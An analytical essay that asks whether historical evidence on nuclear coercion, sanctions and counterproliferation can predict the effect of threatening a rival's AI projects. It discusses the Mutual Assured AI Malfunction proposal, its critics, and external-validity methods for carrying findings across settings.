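# Does evidence from nuclear-era coercion apply to rivalry over AI development?

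## Threats against a rival's AI projects, and why nuclear history is cited

Since the Second World War, governments have used sanctions, sabotage and air strikes to stop other states from acquiring nuclear weapons, and have often threatened such measures without carrying them out. Specialists call this counterproliferation. Since 2025, security writers have argued over whether similar pressure could restrain work on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A few companies, known as frontier developers, build these systems, mostly in the United States and China, and train them in very large data centres. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) is a collection of papers on how the race between the two countries could cause instability, commissioned by Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania centre, and the research organisation RAND.

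If one state threatens to sabotage a rival's AI projects, or to cut off the chips they run on, a negotiated limit on AI could become more likely or less. The threatened government may decide that continuing is too risky and that a deal would be better. Or it may hide its work, speed it up, and conclude that a state which makes such threats once will make them again whatever anyone signs. Either reaction would be reasonable, and governments have not bargained over AI for long enough to show which is more common. They have bargained over nuclear programmes, and threatened and attacked them, for some eighty years, which is the most obvious reason for citing nuclear history.

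### The terms

Coercion means using threats or limited harm to change what another state decides to do. For example, in the mid-1970s the United States called into question its reactor financing and military support for South Korea until Seoul cancelled the purchase of a French plant that could have supplied plutonium for bombs. Coercion differs from destroying a programme so thoroughly that its owner's decisions no longer matter, though a single air strike may do some of both.

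Deterrence is coercion that aims to keep a target from starting something. During the Cold War, for example, Washington and Moscow each kept missiles ready so that the other would never launch first. Compellence aims to make a target stop or undo something it is already doing. The United States and the European Union, for example, imposed oil and banking sanctions on Iran in 2012 in response to uranium enrichment that had been running for years. Strategists usually expect compellence to be harder, because the target has to back down publicly.

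Threats work only if giving in brings relief, and the promise of that relief is called assurance. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 in return for an end to its isolation. Eight years later its ruler was overthrown with help from NATO aircraft, and North Korean officials have cited this as a reason to keep their own weapons.

External validity is the degree to which a finding holds for cases other than those it came from. Even if American pressure stopped South Korea, which relied on American troops, from building nuclear weapons, it might not stop a country that has no alliance with Washington to lose. South Korea is the source case, which supplies the finding, and the other country is the target case, to which someone wants to apply it. A reference class is the set of past cases that someone treats as comparable to the one being judged. An estimate of how often attacks end nuclear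 programmes may depend on whether it counts only Israel's raids on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, or also the wartime sabotage of heavy-water production in Norway.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The debate over AI took its present shape in March 2025 with *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper describes a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.

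The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. If one state builds it alone and loses control of it, everyone is in danger. If the state keeps control, it may soon have weapons that no rival can match, perhaps including some that cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent. Other powers face a threat to their survival either way, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect them to disable the project before it succeeds. The threatened actions range from covert interference with a model's training to physical damage to data centres. The threat applies to "any state's aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", not to ordinary commercial AI.

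*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defence of the proposal, names an "intelligence recursion" as especially worth deterring. In such a recursion, AI systems carry out AI research and development with full autonomy, and each generation designs the next. In principle this makes MAIM a case of deterrence, since the forbidden step lies in the future. In practice the distinction between deterrence and compellence may be unclear, because the companies and data centres that would run a recursion are already at work, and a government told to halt some of that work will experience the demand as compellence.

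MAIM is one part of a three-part strategy, alongside nonproliferation, which includes keeping advanced chips out of the wrong hands, and competitiveness, which means keeping pace with rivals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they advocate attacks on anyone's AI facilities. They argue that MAIM may soon exist between major powers anyway, and they suggest ways to make it stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which maps several possible futures for AI governance, also treats mutual threats of sabotage as a situation states might fall into by default.

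The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other with nuclear weapons without suffering ruin in return. The proposal borrows the idea that shared vulnerability can restrain both sides, but its mechanism is different. Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend the proposal, point out that MAD works through retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM works through pre-emption, which they compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development. They call the parallel with MAD "pedagogical" and rest their case on features of AI itself. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, raises the same difference as an objection. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he writes that MAIM "inverts" the logic of MAD, because peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to gain anything by striking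 first.

If that is right, the history of counterproliferation bears most closely on MAIM, and the superpower standoff matters less than the name suggests. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites precedents that fit this reading: American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. They are still awkward precedents, because in each case only one side sabotaged the other, while MAIM supposes that both sides can. Each was also a secret operation that worked by causing delay. Such an operation is hard to treat as a threat made to win a concession, since a victim who does not know of the attack cannot bargain over the next one.

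The proposal's most important claim for negotiated limits is that threats come first and agreements grow out of them. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals will not accept a voluntary halt unless someone can detect and stop cheating. They also argue that states will not rush to build the means of verification without a strong reason, which the danger of sabotage would give them. Deterrence could then begin with what each state can do alone and develop into international inspection, with MAIM restraining rivals for some years in between. Reluctant states could come under pressure to accept an arrangement that benefits both sides.

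This sequence has a gap concerning assurance. Hendrycks and Khoja hold that no state can rely on a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully; they say such a promise by the United States would not reassure Russia. The same distrust should extend to a promise to leave compliant projects alone, and without that promise the target gains little by complying. Inspection lets the threatening state learn whether a data centre is within the limit, but it helps the data centre's owner less, because the owner must still trust the other side to show restraint. Mutual vulnerability may fill part of the gap, since either party could answer a broken promise in kind. Whether that is enough is an empirical question that the argument for MAIM does not settle.

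Critics question both whether the threat is feasible and what effects it would have. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) doubts that states can observe a rival's progress reliably enough. Mazarr doubts that either Washington or Beijing could disable the other's many AI sites without nuclear weapons, and he expects mutual threats to produce a hair-trigger balance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects become resistant to sabotage, states will have only the threat of missile attack left.

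The proposed alternatives also draw on nuclear history. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, and that each make its AI infrastructure and society resilient enough to withstand an attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also make resilience central and say they were inspired by the developments that stabilised the superpower rivalry. The same history can be used to argue for leaving AI projects exposed or for protecting them, because MAD combined vulnerable cities with protected retaliatory forces. Advocates of MAIM treat AI projects like the cities, while their critics treat them like the forces, and nothing in the Cold War settles which comparison fits a data centre.

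### What scholars use the nuclear comparison for

Doubts about the whole comparison are older than MAIM. In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, McNamara (2024) reports that some commentators find nuclear analogies useful when the way ahead is uncertain, while others think they distract from the new rules AI will need. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) recently took the sceptical view, finding a "category error" in the official AI plans of both the United States and China. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that states compete over its inputs, such as chip factories and talent, so a treaty that caps the number of weapons has nothing suitable to count.

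This objection might defeat the comparison if it had to be close to be useful. The most systematic reply comes from Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on the nuclear domain to derive lessons for AI governance. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, pairing "artificial intelligence" with words such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", and found further works through reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear experience. She excluded those that engaged too little with any nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or argued for extending existing law to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons.

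The works fall into four problem areas:

- The early development of a transformative technology. These authors study the years around the first atomic bombs, including the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to place dangerous nuclear activities under an international monopoly.
- International security and strategy. MAIM belongs here, along with models of technology races and studies of how the United States shared nuclear safety techniques with its rivals.
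- International institutions and agreements. Many of these works ask whether AI needs a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, or whether governments could control chips as they control uranium and plutonium.
- Domestic safety regulation. The models are nuclear power regulators and the liability rules for reactor accidents.

Threats of harm have a small place in this literature. Apart from MAIM, the clearest example in Hatz's account is from 2022, when Baum and colleagues suggested that credible threats of retaliation for attacks on essential AI infrastructure could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully. Her search terms may partly explain this, since the examples she gives name treaties, institutions and technologies, but not sanctions or air strikes. Even so, scholars of AI governance seem to have used the history of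 nuclear agreements much more than the history of nuclear coercion.

Hatz's central finding is that authors use the comparison in several ways that do not require AI and nuclear technology to be closely alike. Analysts borrow terms such as "deterrence" and "stability" to describe a strategic situation precisely, including how it differs from the nuclear one. The comparison also provides cautions, some of which come from the differences. For example, copying the IAEA would probably fail because its inspectors deal with physical material, while much of AI is software that changes quickly. Finally, the comparison widens the range of policies that people are willing to discuss. Statesmen once seriously considered handing the atomic bomb to an international body, which makes a similar proposal for AI sound less eccentric.

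This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the comparison because AI is not a bomb, but a weaker one to anyone who asks whether a particular lesson is true. A sample of works that draw nuclear lessons will naturally contain uses for them, and it could easily miss an author who weighed the comparison and dropped it. Hatz herself passes on warnings from the works she reviewed that history has no direct counterfactual and that nuclear weapons were invented only once.

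Her category of cautions also needs dividing, because some cautions need external validity just as much as recommendations do. The argument about the IAEA uses a difference between nuclear technology and AI to raise a doubt, so the two domains need to be alike only in the task of inspection. The usual lesson from the Baruch Plan instead uses a similarity to make a prediction. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance, and that they infer that AI proposals which lock in one country's lead will look unfair to its rivals. That may well be right, but it holds only if today's rivals resemble the Soviet Union of 1946 in whatever made the plan unacceptable.

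People who borrow nuclear terms can also borrow a prediction. Calling mutual threats of sabotage "deterrence" only describes them, but expecting them to keep the peace because nuclear deterrence did is a prediction. So is expecting them to lead to inspections because nuclear rivals eventually accepted inspections. Opponents of sabotage make the same kind of prediction when they argue that it would drive AI projects underground because attacks on nuclear sites did that to nuclear programmes. External validity is needed only for claims that something will work or fail with AI because it did in the nuclear case. These claims also have to be tested before anyone can say whether threatening a rival's AI projects would bring a negotiated limit closer.

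## Splitting a historical finding into parts that can be compared

The claim that American threats stopped South Korea's plutonium plan has several parts: who received the threat, what the threat was, what the government then did, and in what circumstances. A difference in any of these can spoil a comparison with AI, so the first step is to list them and set the matching part of the AI question beside each.

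Social scientists usually split a finding into four parts. Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, trace the scheme to Cronbach and Shapiro, who in 1982 distinguished units, treatments, outcomes and settings. Other writers call units "populations" and settings "contexts". The population is the set of actors to whom something happens, here the governments under pressure. The treatment is what happens to them, the outcome is the result the analyst measures, and the context is the surrounding conditions.

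| Part | South Korea, mid-1970s | The AI question |
|---|---|---|
| Population | An ally that relied on American troops and had no nuclear weapons | A rival great power that has nuclear weapons, together with its AI companies |
| Treatment | A threat to withhold reactor financing and military support | A threat to sabotage data centres |
| Outcome | Seoul cancelled a purchase from France | Both sides accept a limit on AI development and keep to it |
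| Context | South Korea had just joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and few countries sold such plants | No treaty limits how capable AI may become, and companies sell the technology worldwide |

The two columns differ in every row. The South Korean case can still be useful, because many differences do not affect how a government responds to a threat. The differences that matter are effect modifiers, which are features of a case that strengthen, weaken or reverse a cause's effect. South Korea's reliance on American troops is probably one. The difference between handling plutonium and handling data matters only if it changes something else, such as what the owner could lose or what a rival can see.

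Findley and colleagues add mechanisms and time to the four parts, and they separate two kinds of inference that people often confuse. Generalisability concerns inferences from a sample to the population it came from, such as from South Korea to other American allies that considered building a bomb. Transportability concerns inferences to a different population, which are usually harder to support. Every inference from nuclear programmes to AI is of this second kind.

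Published studies usually give little help in applying their findings to other settings. Findley and colleagues coded more than 1,000 articles from 12 social science journals and found that about 65 per cent touched on external validity, but very few discussed it in a section of its own. Anyone applying a finding about nuclear coercion elsewhere will therefore often have to work out its limits from the cases behind it.

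### Deterring use and deterring development

The most common mismatch in the debate over MAIM, the proposed regime of mutual sabotage threats, is in the outcome to be deterred. Mutual assured destruction deterred states from using weapons they already had, whereas MAIM has to deter them from developing a capability. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the red line under mutual assured destruction is launching nuclear weapons, so a rival may own them without provoking a response. The long peace between the superpowers is therefore evidence about launching. If anything, the Cold War suggests that deterrence does not prevent development, since the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads while each deterred the other from using them.

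Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work and check MAIM against each. They find that it lacks four: a clear red line, good visibility of what the rival is doing, reliable attribution, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure whether it meets the other three, which require that the means of retaliation survive a first strike, that retaliation succeed, and that states keep control of their own weapons.

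The checklist is useful, but it comes from a system of retaliation, and some of its items are only loosely relevant to a threat to stop a project before it succeeds. Missiles that can survive a surprise attack, for example, are not needed to disable a data centre. A state that wants to disable one must still know which activity is forbidden, whether the rival has begun it, and whether sabotage would halt it. Other critics concentrate on the same points. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argues that red lines for AI development are unclear and hard to monitor, and questions whether sabotage can deny a rival progress. Arnold treats observation as the central problem.

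Wildeford and Delaney point to a better source of evidence in a footnote. They write that for states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise as nuclear powers, building the weapon is itself the red line. That is the outcome MAIM needs. They add that this line is fairly clear and visible, unlike the line around some forms of advanced AI. This may overstate how clear the nuclear line is, because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors and for bombs, and Iran disputed for years which side of the line it was on.

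A commenter on their article defends MAIM by narrowing what it forbids. The commenter would draw the red line at using thousands of AI systems for fully automated AI research, arguing that this would probably take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja also focus on this "intelligence recursion". If they are right, the closest nuclear comparison is with governments that held back from one step, such as enriching uranium beyond a certain level, not those that gave up nuclear technology altogether.

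Counterproliferation cases match the AI rivalry better on outcomes than the superpower standoff does, but worse on populations. Most targets of counterproliferation were weaker than the states that pressed them and had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them. Wildeford and Delaney point out that threats of retaliation could deter the sabotage itself, and they cite the 2018 American nuclear policy review, which raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The superpower standoff resembles the AI rivalry in who is involved, and counterproliferation resembles it in what one side wants to prevent, but no body of nuclear evidence matches it well on both.

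### Whether "threat" and "agreement" mean the same thing

Two cases can share a label even though different causes produced their results. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, write every general causal claim in the form "α causes β in γ", where α is the cause, β the effect and γ the conditions. Such a claim can fail in four ways. The cause may be something other than α, the effect may be something other than β, the conditions may be something other than γ, or there may be no causal link.

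They illustrate this with an imaginary experiment. A court in Riverside County, California, assigns residents at random to receive either an ordinary reminder that they must report for jury service or a postcard that warns of fines or imprisonment. Turnout is 10 per cent higher among those who receive the warning, and the researchers announce that enforcement messages work. They repeat the experiment in neighbouring Orange County, which is richer, and find no effect.

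Even the Riverside result may be mislabeled. The warning was also longer than the reminder, and the extra length might have caught people's attention. The clerks might have counted people with a valid excuse as having turned up. Random assignment doesn't prevent either mistake, because both concern how the researchers label the cause and the effect. Getting these labels right is called construct validity.

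The South Korean case raises the same doubt about the word "threat". The United States was pressing an ally, and Seoul could give up the French plant and still have American troops on its soil. If South Korea gave up the plant mainly because it expected continued protection, "threats stop nuclear programmes" identifies the wrong cause. A threat to sabotage a rival's data centres would then lack the main thing that persuaded South Korea, since it comes with no protection. The effects of the threat and the protection are hard to separate because South Korea received both together.

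"Agreement" can also refer to different things. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran restricted Iranian enrichment in return for sanctions relief but did not restrict American enrichment. A negotiated limit between AI rivals would presumably bind both. Cold War arms treaties bound both superpowers, but neither side obtained them by threatening to bomb the other's weapons factories. Someone who uses the whole nuclear record to argue that threats lead to agreements may be taking the threats from one group of cases and the agreements from another.

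Esterling and colleagues also propose a more general definition of external validity, which they consider easier to satisfy than the usual one. They count a claim as externally valid when it correctly names the conditions that let the cause work, however narrow those conditions are. "A threat to withdraw protection can stop an ally that depends on it" might be valid in this sense and still be no evidence about sabotage between great powers. It could have some bearing on a country that depends on its rival for chips, but that is a different AI question. Failures are also useful under this definition, because a threat that failed against one government and succeeded against a similar one helps to identify the condition that made the difference.

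### Carrying over the direction or the size of an effect

The effect of a threat on negotiations is the chance of a deal with the threat minus the chance without it. *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication* (Slough and Tyson 2025) distinguishes two ways in which such an effect can hold in another setting. It has exact external validity if it has the same size in both settings, and sign-congruent external validity if it has the same sign. If threats raised the chance of a nuclear deal by 20 percentage points, exact external validity would mean that they also raise the chance of an AI deal by 20 points, and sign-congruent external validity would mean only that they raise it.

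To apply the size of a historical effect to a new setting, an analyst needs treatments and outcomes that match closely, and has to adjust for every effect modifier that differs between the settings. If the analyst applies only the direction of the effect, the settings can differ a good deal, as long as no difference is strong enough to reverse it.

Whether threats help or hurt negotiated limits is disputed, though, because a threat creates both fear, which makes a deal more likely, and distrust, which makes one less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in nuclear cases fear raises the chance of a deal by 15 percentage points and distrust lowers it by 10, so the threat raises it by 5. If fear raises the chance by 10 points with AI and distrust lowers it by 15, the threat lowers it by 5, even though each reaction still has the same kind of effect. Inferring from nuclear cases whether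 a threat would help or hurt with AI therefore requires knowing something about the size of each effect.

Knowing only the direction of an effect is often not enough to make a decision. Evidence that threats make a deal more likely would not be enough to recommend them, because the gain might be only one percentage point and come with a serious risk of war. If the evidence showed that threats make a deal less likely, though, the direction alone would be a good reason not to use them for that purpose.

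Even comparing signs requires checking how researchers obtained them. Slough and Tyson call two studies harmonised when they make the same comparison and measure the result in the same way. Two trials that give patients different doses of a drug are not harmonised, and a difference between their results may come from the dose, even if the drug works identically in both places. Slough and Tyson call this an artifactual discrepancy, and use the term target discrepancy when the effect itself changes between settings.

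Two studies of nuclear coercion could easily report opposite effects without contradicting each other. One might compare governments that faced threats with governments that did not, and count signed agreements. Another might compare countries whose reactors were bombed with countries that faced only threats, and count years of delay. An attack that slowed a programme and also ended the talks would add years of delay but reduce the chance of a signed agreement.

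Slough and Tyson prove that, leaving aside random error in the estimates, harmonised studies share a sign if and only if the underlying mechanism has the same sign in every setting. Without harmonisation, two studies can have different signs when the mechanism works the same way everywhere, or the same sign when it does not. Adding more mismatched studies does not fix this, and may enlarge the range of situations in which signs conflict. The proof shows that such conflicts are possible, not that any given pair of studies has one. That possibility is still a good reason not to settle the matter by counting how many studies of nuclear threats fall on each side.

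All this assumes that the settings share a mechanism. Slough and Tyson (2024), in *External Validity and Evidence Accumulation*, treat causal mechanisms as central to linking findings from different places and times. Mutual assured destruction works through retaliation and MAIM through pre-emption, so the success of the first does not establish even the direction of the second's effect.

### Reweighting by type of case

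Sometimes the parts do match, and the settings differ mainly in how common each type of case is. The remedy is then simple arithmetic. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, describes the version that the economists Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer used to predict how job-training programmes would do in new locations. The analyst finds the effect within each type of case in the source, and then averages these effects using the mix of types in the target:

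E = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₖEₖ

Here E is the predicted effect in the target, E₁ is the effect within the first type of case, and w₁ is the share of the target that belongs to that type. The shares add up to 1.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that coercion succeeded in half of the cases where a nuclear programme depended on a single site and in a fifth of the cases where the programme was dispersed. If 70 per cent of the programmes in the source record were single-site and 30 per cent were dispersed, the overall success rate is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.41. If only 10 per cent of the target cases resemble the single-site type and 90 per cent the dispersed type, the rate falls to 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.23. Applying the 0.41 to the target cases would overstate the chance of success by 18 percentage points, or nearly four-fifths of the correct figure, even though 0.41 is correct for the source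 record.

When there is only one rival, the shares become probabilities. An analyst who sees a 10 per cent chance that the rival's AI project depends on one data centre, and so resembles a single-site programme, gets the same predicted success rate of 0.23. Each further 10 points of probability add 3 points to that rate. Two people who disagree about the prediction can then check whether they disagree about the nuclear record or about how likely the rival is to depend on one data centre.

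The success rate includes some programmes that would have stopped without any pressure, so it doesn't measure the effect of coercion. Suppose further that 10 per cent of single-site programmes and 25 per cent of dispersed ones would have ended anyway. The effect of coercion is then 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 for single-site programmes and 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05 for dispersed ones. The average effect is 0.265 with the 70/30 mix and −0.005, or almost zero, with the 10/90 mix. The predicted success rate of 23 per cent is still correct for the 10/90 mix, but about as many programmes would have stopped without coercion.

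The method rests on three conditions, which Munger sets out for the training programmes:

- Once the analyst has sorted cases by type, no other difference between the settings affects the result.
- The treatment is the same in both settings, or differs only in ways that do not matter.
- Every type of case that occurs in the target also occurs in the source. This is the overlap condition, which Munger calls the support condition.

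Munger says the method's assumptions are strictly false but close enough to the truth to be useful for job training. Nuclear programmes and AI projects differ much more than two training schemes do, and the difference is clearest in the overlap condition.

A trained AI model is a file that someone can copy to another site and run there, which no nuclear programme could do with its enriched uranium. Suppose an analyst thinks this feature changes how coercion works and adds a new type for it. The new type makes up 60 per cent of the target, the single-site type 10 per cent and the dispersed type 30 per cent. The two known types contribute 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.11 to the predicted success rate. The new type could contribute anything from 0, if coercion always fails against it, to 0.6, if coercion always works. The prediction therefore runs from 0.11 to 0.71, and further research on nuclear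 programmes would not narrow the uncertainty that comes from the new type.

One response is to leave out the new type and predict only for the 40 per cent of the target for which the source provides evidence. Within that part the success rate is 0.11 ÷ 0.4, or about 0.28. Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer did this by restricting their comparisons to groups present in both locations. This avoids claims the source can't support, but it may leave out the cases that people most want to know about.

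The other response is to use theory. An analyst might argue that a project whose product can be moved within hours is at least as hard to stop as a dispersed nuclear programme. If so, the success rate against it is at most 0.2, and the overall prediction lies between 0.11 and 0.23. That range is narrow enough to use, but its upper limit is based on an argument, not on observed cases. A reader who thinks that copies are easy to trace, or worthless without a huge data centre to run them, can reject the argument and return to the wide range.

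### Findings that expire

The overlap condition can fail because circumstances change over time, even in an otherwise sound analysis. Munger uses "temporal validity" for external validity when the target lies in the future, as it does in every prediction. During the Cold War, Western scholars became expert at interpreting the Soviet leadership's secretive communications, but most of that expertise was of little use after 1989. Before smartphones spread, censorship reliably gave governments favourable news coverage. Studies from that period could not have allowed for smartphones, because no country had them. Findley and colleagues point out more generally that nobody can verify an inference about the future at the time of the study.

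Munger concedes that the extreme version of his argument, in which all old knowledge becomes worthless, cannot be right. Some of it must carry over, and deciding how much requires a judgement about similarity that statistical methods cannot eliminate. He also thinks other sources of error are more pressing for most questions in social science. He is concerned with subjects that change quickly, and his main example is behaviour on the internet.

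AI also changes faster than nuclear technology did. Iran's first centrifuges followed a European design from the 1970s, so an estimate of how long enrichment takes could remain useful for decades. Estimates about AI may need replacing within months. The reply to Wildeford and Delaney, for instance, relies on an intelligence recursion taking long enough for rivals to notice it and act. If progress shortened that period to a few weeks, governments would have much less time to make a threat and negotiate over it, even if they reacted to threats exactly as they did in the 1970s.

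Some parts of a finding can therefore go out of date faster than others. Evidence from decades ago may still support the claim that a government fears attack after giving up its means of defence, because that claim is about political leaders. Claims about how much a rival can see, or how long sabotage would delay a project, depend on the technology of the time. Anyone who applies a nuclear finding that combines these claims should put a date on each one and look for recent evidence on the technical ones before relying on the whole finding.

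## What sanctions and explicit threats achieved in the nuclear record

Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, thinks that American sanctions have done a great deal to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, even though sanctions have seldom succeeded against weapons programmes already under way. In his book *Stopping the Bomb*, which Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) discussed in a published roundtable, he examined 22 cases of sanctions against such programmes and judged that three, or 14 per cent, succeeded. That low rate supports the common belief that sanctions do not stop a government that wants the bomb.

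### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, attributed the low success rate to a selection effect, meaning that the visible cases are not a fair sample of those that matter. In the 1970s Congress passed laws that committed the United States to punish states that took certain steps towards a nuclear weapon. From then on, governments considering a weapons programme had reason to expect sanctions, and those that relied on American trade, aid or troops would probably not start one. The governments that started anyway were mostly isolated and had already taken sanctions into account, so the United States ended up punishing those least likely to give in.

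Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 governments would start a nuclear weapons programme if there were no sanctions. Twelve depend on the United States and drop the idea because they expect sanctions. The other eight go ahead, the United States imposes sanctions on all of them, and one gives up. The visible success rate is one in eight, although the prospect or use of sanctions stopped 13 of the 20 governments.

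The visible rate would also be one in eight if the twelve had never wanted a bomb, so Miller needed evidence about governments that did not start weapons programmes. He used a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and found that, after the American laws, states that depended more on the United States were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. In the roundtable he adds that no country firmly aligned with Washington has begun a weapons programme since the late 1970s, while several others have.

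His theory also explains why imposed sanctions sometimes succeed. They should work when they surprise the target. South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before the laws existed and did not expect punishment. Iraq and, for a time, Iran faced broader international sanctions than they had probably expected. All four governments gave way, but the count includes only three successes, so the total may depend on whether a temporary concession counts as one.

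The main methodological objection is that several things changed at about the same time. Matthew Fuhrmann, a reviewer in the roundtable, points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970, and that a statistical model could hardly separate its effect from that of laws passed a few years later. Another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, points to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries formed in the mid-1970s to restrict sales of nuclear equipment. Miller replies that four states, Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa, began weapons programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty was already in force. He also argues that export controls cannot explain why only states close to Washington stopped launching new programmes, since the controls applied to everyone.

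Those are good replies, but Miller's measure of dependence and the South Korean case both combine what a government could lose with what makes it feel safe. South Korea already had American troops when it began its programme, which is evidence against protection being the whole explanation.

Macdonald also observes that the book infers what governments thought mostly from what they did. Taiwan, for example, may have believed American threats but continued its nuclear work because it expected Washington to abandon it anyway, or because it hoped to keep the work secret. Miller agrees that more evidence from the targets' own records would have improved the book, and blames language barriers and a shortage of declassified documents. Jayita Sarkar, a historian, doubts that the American threat was as consistent as Miller suggests. The Carter administration used waivers to keep supplying India with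 nuclear fuel after Congress tightened the law in 1978, and Washington overlooked Pakistan's programme while it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

The deterrent effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. It was also limited to states that needed something from Washington, so it may not extend to rivals that do not.

### Threats of force

Threats to sabotage data centres have more in common with threats of force than with sanctions. The largest body of evidence on threats of force is Todd Sechser's data set of 210 threats made between 1918 and 2001. In each, one or more states demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. Because some threats were made jointly, the data set contains 242 challenger-target pairs. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) used the data to examine whether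 nuclear weapons make such threats more effective.

Sechser and Fuhrmann count a threat as successful only if the target voluntarily met every demand and the challenger used no force. The ultimatum to Iraq to leave Kuwait in 1991 therefore counts as a failure, because Iraq rejected it and the American-led coalition had to fight. Slightly more than 30 per cent of all threats succeeded, with a rate of 20 per cent for challengers with nuclear weapons and 32 per cent for those without. After adjusting for conventional strength, the stakes and other influences, they estimated the chance of success at 29 per cent for nuclear challengers and 41 per cent for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. They conclude that nuclear weapons add nothing to a state's power to compel, not that they reduce it.

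Their explanation is that states usually use compellence to seek things a nuclear weapon cannot deliver. A nuclear weapon cannot free a hostage, and it would ruin a disputed city. Using one would also provoke an international backlash that would hurt the challenger far more than winning most demands would help it, so the target does not believe the threat.

Sechser and Fuhrmann found little sign that nuclear states lower their success rate by choosing harder disputes. About 51 per cent of the demands by nuclear-armed challengers concerned territory or leadership, the issues on which targets resist most, compared with 72 per cent of the demands by other states. The United States also failed to recover captives from North Korea in 1968, Cambodia in 1975 and Iran in 1979, although the targets would have lost little materially by releasing them. A further model, which estimated both who makes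 threats and whose threats succeed, produced similar results.

Little of the data is relevant to a rivalry between the United States and China, because the chapter's case lists contain only seven pairs of challenger and target in which both had nuclear weapons. Three threats succeeded. The Soviet Union threatened Britain over Suez in 1956, and the United States threatened the Soviet Union over missiles in Cuba in 1962 and a submarine base there in 1970. Three Soviet threats against China failed, as did India's against Pakistan in 2001. Seven cases are too few to estimate how often such threats work, and none of the challengers demanded that its rival stop developing a technology at home.

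Among threats by nuclear-armed states, the closest to such a demand is probably the American insistence that Iraq readmit weapons inspectors. Iraq gave in to it in 1997 but refused the same demand about a year later, in 1998.

### Threats to use nuclear weapons

The main objection to Sechser and Fuhrmann's statistics is that they compare states that have nuclear weapons with states that do not, whether or not anyone mentioned the weapons. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser examined the 50 pairs attributed to nuclear-armed challengers and found an actual nuclear threat in six. Sechser and Fuhrmann knew this, and wanted to test the common belief that having nuclear weapons helps a state in every crisis. Their result counts against that belief, but it is weak evidence about what happens when a state threatens to use the weapons.

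Downes and Glaser therefore compiled their own list. They looked for cases in which a state demanded a change to the status quo and threatened to use nuclear weapons, either explicitly or through an act such as putting bombers on alert. They found ten such threats since 1945 and judged that three succeeded.

| Year | Challenger and target | Demand | Path | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States, Japan | Surrender | Surprise | Success |
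| 1956 | Soviet Union, Britain and France | Leave the Suez Canal region | Surprise | Failure |
| 1958 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Selection | Failure |
| 1961 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Selection | Failure |
| 1962 | United States, Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Both | Success |
| June 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Return to border talks | Selection | Failure |
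| August 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Return to border talks | Selection | Success |
| October 1969 | United States, Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Selection | Failure |
| 1973 | United States, Egypt | Withdraw a request for foreign troops | Surprise | Failure |
| 2001–02 | India, Pakistan | End support for terrorism | Selection | Failure |

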